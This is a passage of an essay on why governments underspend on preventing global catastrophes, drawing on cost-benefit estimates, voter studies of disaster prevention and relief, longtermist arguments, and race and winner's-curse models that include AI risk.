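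On the total view, the factor becomes enormous if humanity gets through a dangerous period and then lasts a very long time. With the estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, it is more than a trillion, even if only one in a hundred of the catastrophes prevented would have ended in extinction. On a strict person-affecting view, the factor stays close to 1. Whether the absence of future generations creates the largest gap or a fairly small one therefore depends on ethics and on how dangerous the distant future will be.

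A large gap between private and social returns raises the best budget by a smaller factor than it raises the return. In Parson's formula, where 1 percent more spending cuts the risk by about α percent, multiplying the benefit by g multiplies the best budget by g^(1/(1+α)). If α is 1, counting the rest of the world doubles the budget that is best for Americans, and multiplying the benefit by 15 to count later generations nearly quadruples it.

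### Why a country might not buy what pays for itself

If these figures are right, the United States is passing up $1.29 of benefit to its own living citizens for every dollar it would have to spend. That figure excludes benefits to future generations and foreigners, so neglect of those groups cannot explain why the country doesn't spend the money. The United States would have a reason to wait if it expected other countries to pay for the measures, but no other country is about to do so.

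One possible explanation is that the figures are wrong. The list would fail the test for living Americans if it cut the risk by less than about 0.08 points instead of the assumed 0.1. On the less cautious figures, which give a return of more than $20, the list would pass even with a far smaller effect.

The government also has no obligation to fund programmes that pass a cost-benefit test. Since the Reagan administration, presidents have required American agencies to show that the benefits of major regulations exceed their costs, and courts have struck down rules that did not take costs and benefits seriously enough. Cost-benefit analysis therefore mostly stops bad regulations. Congress can leave a worthwhile programme out of the budget without anyone having to justify the decision.

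Somebody has to persuade Congress to act, and the gap between individual and national benefit matters here too. Taxation can make everyone contribute to mitigation without making anyone take an interest in it. Shulman and Thornley point out that many people would benefit from a safer world but few would benefit from working for one, because they would bear much of the burden and get only a small share of the gain. Similarly, Leigh argues in the Australian Treasury lecture that one voter has so little influence over global dangers that studying them brings almost no private reward.

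Suppose a single vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding an election that determines whether the list is funded. Funding it would leave each American about $750 better off after tax, so a selfish voter would gain about a thousandth of a cent on average by voting for it. That is too little to justify even a minute's reading about pandemics. But the net gain to the whole country is $246 billion, which makes the same vote worth about $4,100 on average to Americans as a group. A voter who cares about fellow citizens therefore has a good reason to spend an evening on the subject.

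### Relief wins votes and preparedness does not

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009) examines how American voters respond to government spending on natural disasters. It compares county results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending over the three years before each election, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

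From 1985 to 2004, the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief, about 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, at about $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage within a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. A president could therefore spend $27,000 on relief and gain one vote, or spend it on preparedness and prevent about $400,000 of damage in the long run without gaining any votes. The $7.37 estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from roughly $1.60 to $13, and the next project would probably save less than the average one. But even the low end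 of that range exceeds the dollar spent.

Short-sightedness does not explain well why voters fail to reward preparedness. They did not reward even projects that began and ended within one presidential term, and they did not reward large projects any more than small ones. They also responded about as strongly to relief over three years as to relief in the final year alone.

Who received the money mattered much more. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief for collective purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. A farmer keeps the whole cheque for a ruined crop but shares the benefit of a cleared road with the rest of the county. Few measures against extinction involve direct payments to individuals. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether direct payments for preparedness would win votes.

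### Do voters really dislike prevention?

Voters may want prevention but not know when a politician has provided it. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69 percent said the government should put prevention first and 20 percent said relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

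The survey also described imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster policy. These governors gained 3.3 times as much support from increasing prevention spending as from increasing relief spending. The share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

Survey answers have no direct consequences, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures put to voters between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all such referendums over a similar period. The sample is small, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster. Support for spending more on prevention also fell by 6.6 points between the 2021 survey and a second one in 2023, about twice the fall for relief.

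The two studies are compatible because the survey told people what each governor had done, while few real voters could say whether the president had improved flood defences in their county. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. A politician who believes this has no reason to advertise prevention, so voters don't hear about it and cannot reward it.

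Publicity could help a lot at little cost if voters support prevention but don't notice it, though it won't help much if they reward only money paid to them personally. Both studies concern disasters that people have seen on television, and neither shows how people would vote on preventing a kind of disaster that has never happened.

### Success that nobody can see

A town can see its levee hold back a rising river, but voters can't see protection against extinction work in the same way. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, a government has a 98.15 percent chance of getting through the decade without a global catastrophe if it does nothing, and a 98.25 percent chance if it buys every measure on their list. Voters looking back would almost certainly see ten ordinary years in either case, but the government that bought the measures would have spent $400 billion.

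Officials also can't check their estimates against experience. With a return of $1.29, underestimating the effect of the list by a quarter is enough to make a worthwhile programme look wasteful. Leigh adds in the Australian Treasury lecture that there may be dangers nobody has thought of yet, since a century ago nobody worried about nuclear weapons or rogue superintelligence. People have little incentive to correct even the existing estimates. A fire insurer makes more money if it measures its risks better than its competitors do, but a researcher with a better estimate of extinction risk has nobody to sell it to.

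Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, treats rarity as a separate problem. In the tragedy of the commons, each herder puts too many animals on shared land and the grass runs out. According to *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture Wiener gave for CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, societies can overcome such problems if they learn from experience to act together, but they get no such experience with the rarest catastrophes.

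Wiener identifies three reasons for neglect. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and there is no example of human extinction to recall. They also grow numb as the number of victims rises, so a billion deaths may move them less than one child trapped in a well. And the law does little to deter people from causing a disaster so large that no court could make them pay for the damage.

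The public is often more worried than experts about familiar dangers. Wiener argues that the public is less worried than experts about the rarest ones, and that the best reason to act early on these is our inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty itself. A government unsure how well a new road sign works can put up a few and count the accidents, but it cannot learn about extinction that way.

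COVID suggests that living through a disaster does not always persuade a society to spend enough on preventing the next one. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and Shulman and Thornley report that funding to prevent pandemics has not grown much since. Congress dropped $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention from the bill that became the Inflation Reduction Act, and another law contained only about $2 billion of new money. Voters could remember a pandemic and most of the potential victims were already alive, so neither rarity nor absent generations explains this decision well. Wiener's account fits extinction better than pandemics, where domestic politics seems to be the bigger obstacle.

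### How much would concern for future generations add?

Shulman and Thornley claim that a government would reduce existential risk almost as much by funding everything that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test as by following a "strong longtermist" policy, which treats the absence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss.

They argue that both governments would start with the same measures, such as AI safety research and monitoring for new pathogens, because these protect people alive today as well as future generations. After that, extra money would achieve less and less, as in their example of safer laboratories and a monitoring network.

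Shulman and Thornley accept that the two policies would differ. A strong longtermist government would, for instance, build more refuges and spend more on AI and pandemics. It would probably give nuclear war a lower priority, because Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 percent but the chance of one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects at only 0.1 percent. Preventing such a war would save billions of living people but reduce existential risk only slightly.

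We can test the claim roughly with Jones's model of AI risk, in which money can remove at most half of a 1 percent danger:

| Who counts | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| One later generation as well | 29.5% | 0.56% |
| A hundred later generations as well | 68% | 0.50% |

The selfish policy achieves about two thirds of the reduction that the most generous one does, for less than a quarter of the money. That is a large share, but calling it "almost as much" overstates it. If the risk starts at 0.2 percent, the claim fails completely in this model, because only people who count later generations should then spend anything. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis therefore justifies most of the reduction only when the risk to living people is fairly large.

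Ord had similar doubts. He expected ordinary tests to justify only fairly modest programmes, so concern about future generations would have more to add. He also argued that this concern need not come from adding up trillions of possible lives. Someone might, for example, feel a duty to the past and not want to belong to the generation that breaks a chain of ten thousand others.

Thornley replied that officials can use cost-benefit analysis to decide where to stop spending, but can't use arguments like these, including the duty to one's ancestors, for that purpose. On the cautious figures, the United States should fund a measure if it cuts the chance of global catastrophe by at least 1.5 in a million for every $1 billion it costs. But Ord's point about motivation still holds, because a voter may support a programme out of duty and let officials set its budget.

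### Failures that multiply

A president does not face these failures one at a time. Suppose officials think the list would do half as much good as it really would, and the president expects voters to give credit for only a fifth of the benefit they think they are getting. Both fractions are invented. A dollar that is worth $6.50 to the world, with lives valued in proportion to income, is then worth this much to the president:

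$6.50 × 1/4 × 0.8 × 1/2 × 1/5 = $0.13

The first two fractions leave out foreigners and the children born during the decade. The others account for the mistaken odds and the missing credit.

| What changes | Value to the president |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.13 |
| Children born during the decade count | $0.16 |
| Officials get the odds right | $0.26 |
| Foreigners count | $0.52 |
| Voters give full credit | $0.65 |
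| Officials get the odds right and voters give full credit | $1.29 |
| Foreigners count and voters give full credit | $2.58 |

No single change on this list is enough to make the president spend the dollar, but some pairs are. Getting the odds right adds 13 cents if nothing else changes, and about 65 cents if voters already give full credit. A reform that fails by itself might therefore work very well after another one, and it makes little sense to attribute a certain percentage of the shortfall to free-riding or bad politics. Counting all later generations could be enough without any other reform, but only if the president cared about them personally, since they can't vote.

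Misjudging the risk also does more harm when several companies are racing. Suppose five companies could each release the same AI system, which has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each would release it only if it thought the chance was below 5 percent. Their estimates are 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 percent. The average estimate is correct, but the company that estimated 4 percent releases the system. Shulman and Thornley call this a winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the prize's value.

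### Repairs that make something else worse

If other countries cut their own safety spending by 25 cents for every extra American dollar, the return to living Americans drops from $1.29 to $0.97, and the programme no longer passes the test. Cuts on that scale are unlikely while other governments spend so little, but the problem would grow if they started spending more. That is a good reason to agree on contributions in advance.

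Caring more about the future can also make a race harder to stop. People who value the distant future highly have more to lose if a rival gets to shape it, as well as if humanity goes extinct. While the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, some scientists advocated a preemptive war because they feared totalitarian rule could last for a very long time.

In the race model, speeding up against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 20 to 50 percent. If it also adds one percentage point of extinction risk, speeding up is worthwhile when coming second would destroy more than about 3.3 percent of the future's value, since 0.3 × 3.3 percent is about 1 percent. The total value of the future cancels out, so making a government care more about later generations would not by itself slow it down. To slow down, the government would have to believe that a future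 shaped by its rival would be almost as good as one it shaped itself.

Campaigning for future generations can backfire at home too. Shulman and Thornley worry that voters will fear having to pay heavily for tiny reductions in risk, and will shut longtermists out of politics. Both the living and the unborn would then be worse off, because people who care about the distant future are among the few with a reason to do the unrewarding work of lobbying for safety. Shulman and Thornley therefore want longtermists to commit to asking governments only for what citizens are willing to pay for, including out of moral concern. This promise is hard to enforce, though campaigners who kept it for years would probably earn some trust.

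Successful prevention may also weaken its own support. If people judge dangers by the examples they remember, voters never learn to fear the pandemics that a monitoring network stops early, and the network looks easy to cut.

Precautions against one danger can increase another, a problem Wiener calls a risk-risk trade-off. Delaying advanced AI might also delay a vaccine that would have stopped an engineered virus. A government with a separate office for each danger could easily miss such trade-offs, because each office would count only the risk it was set up to reduce.
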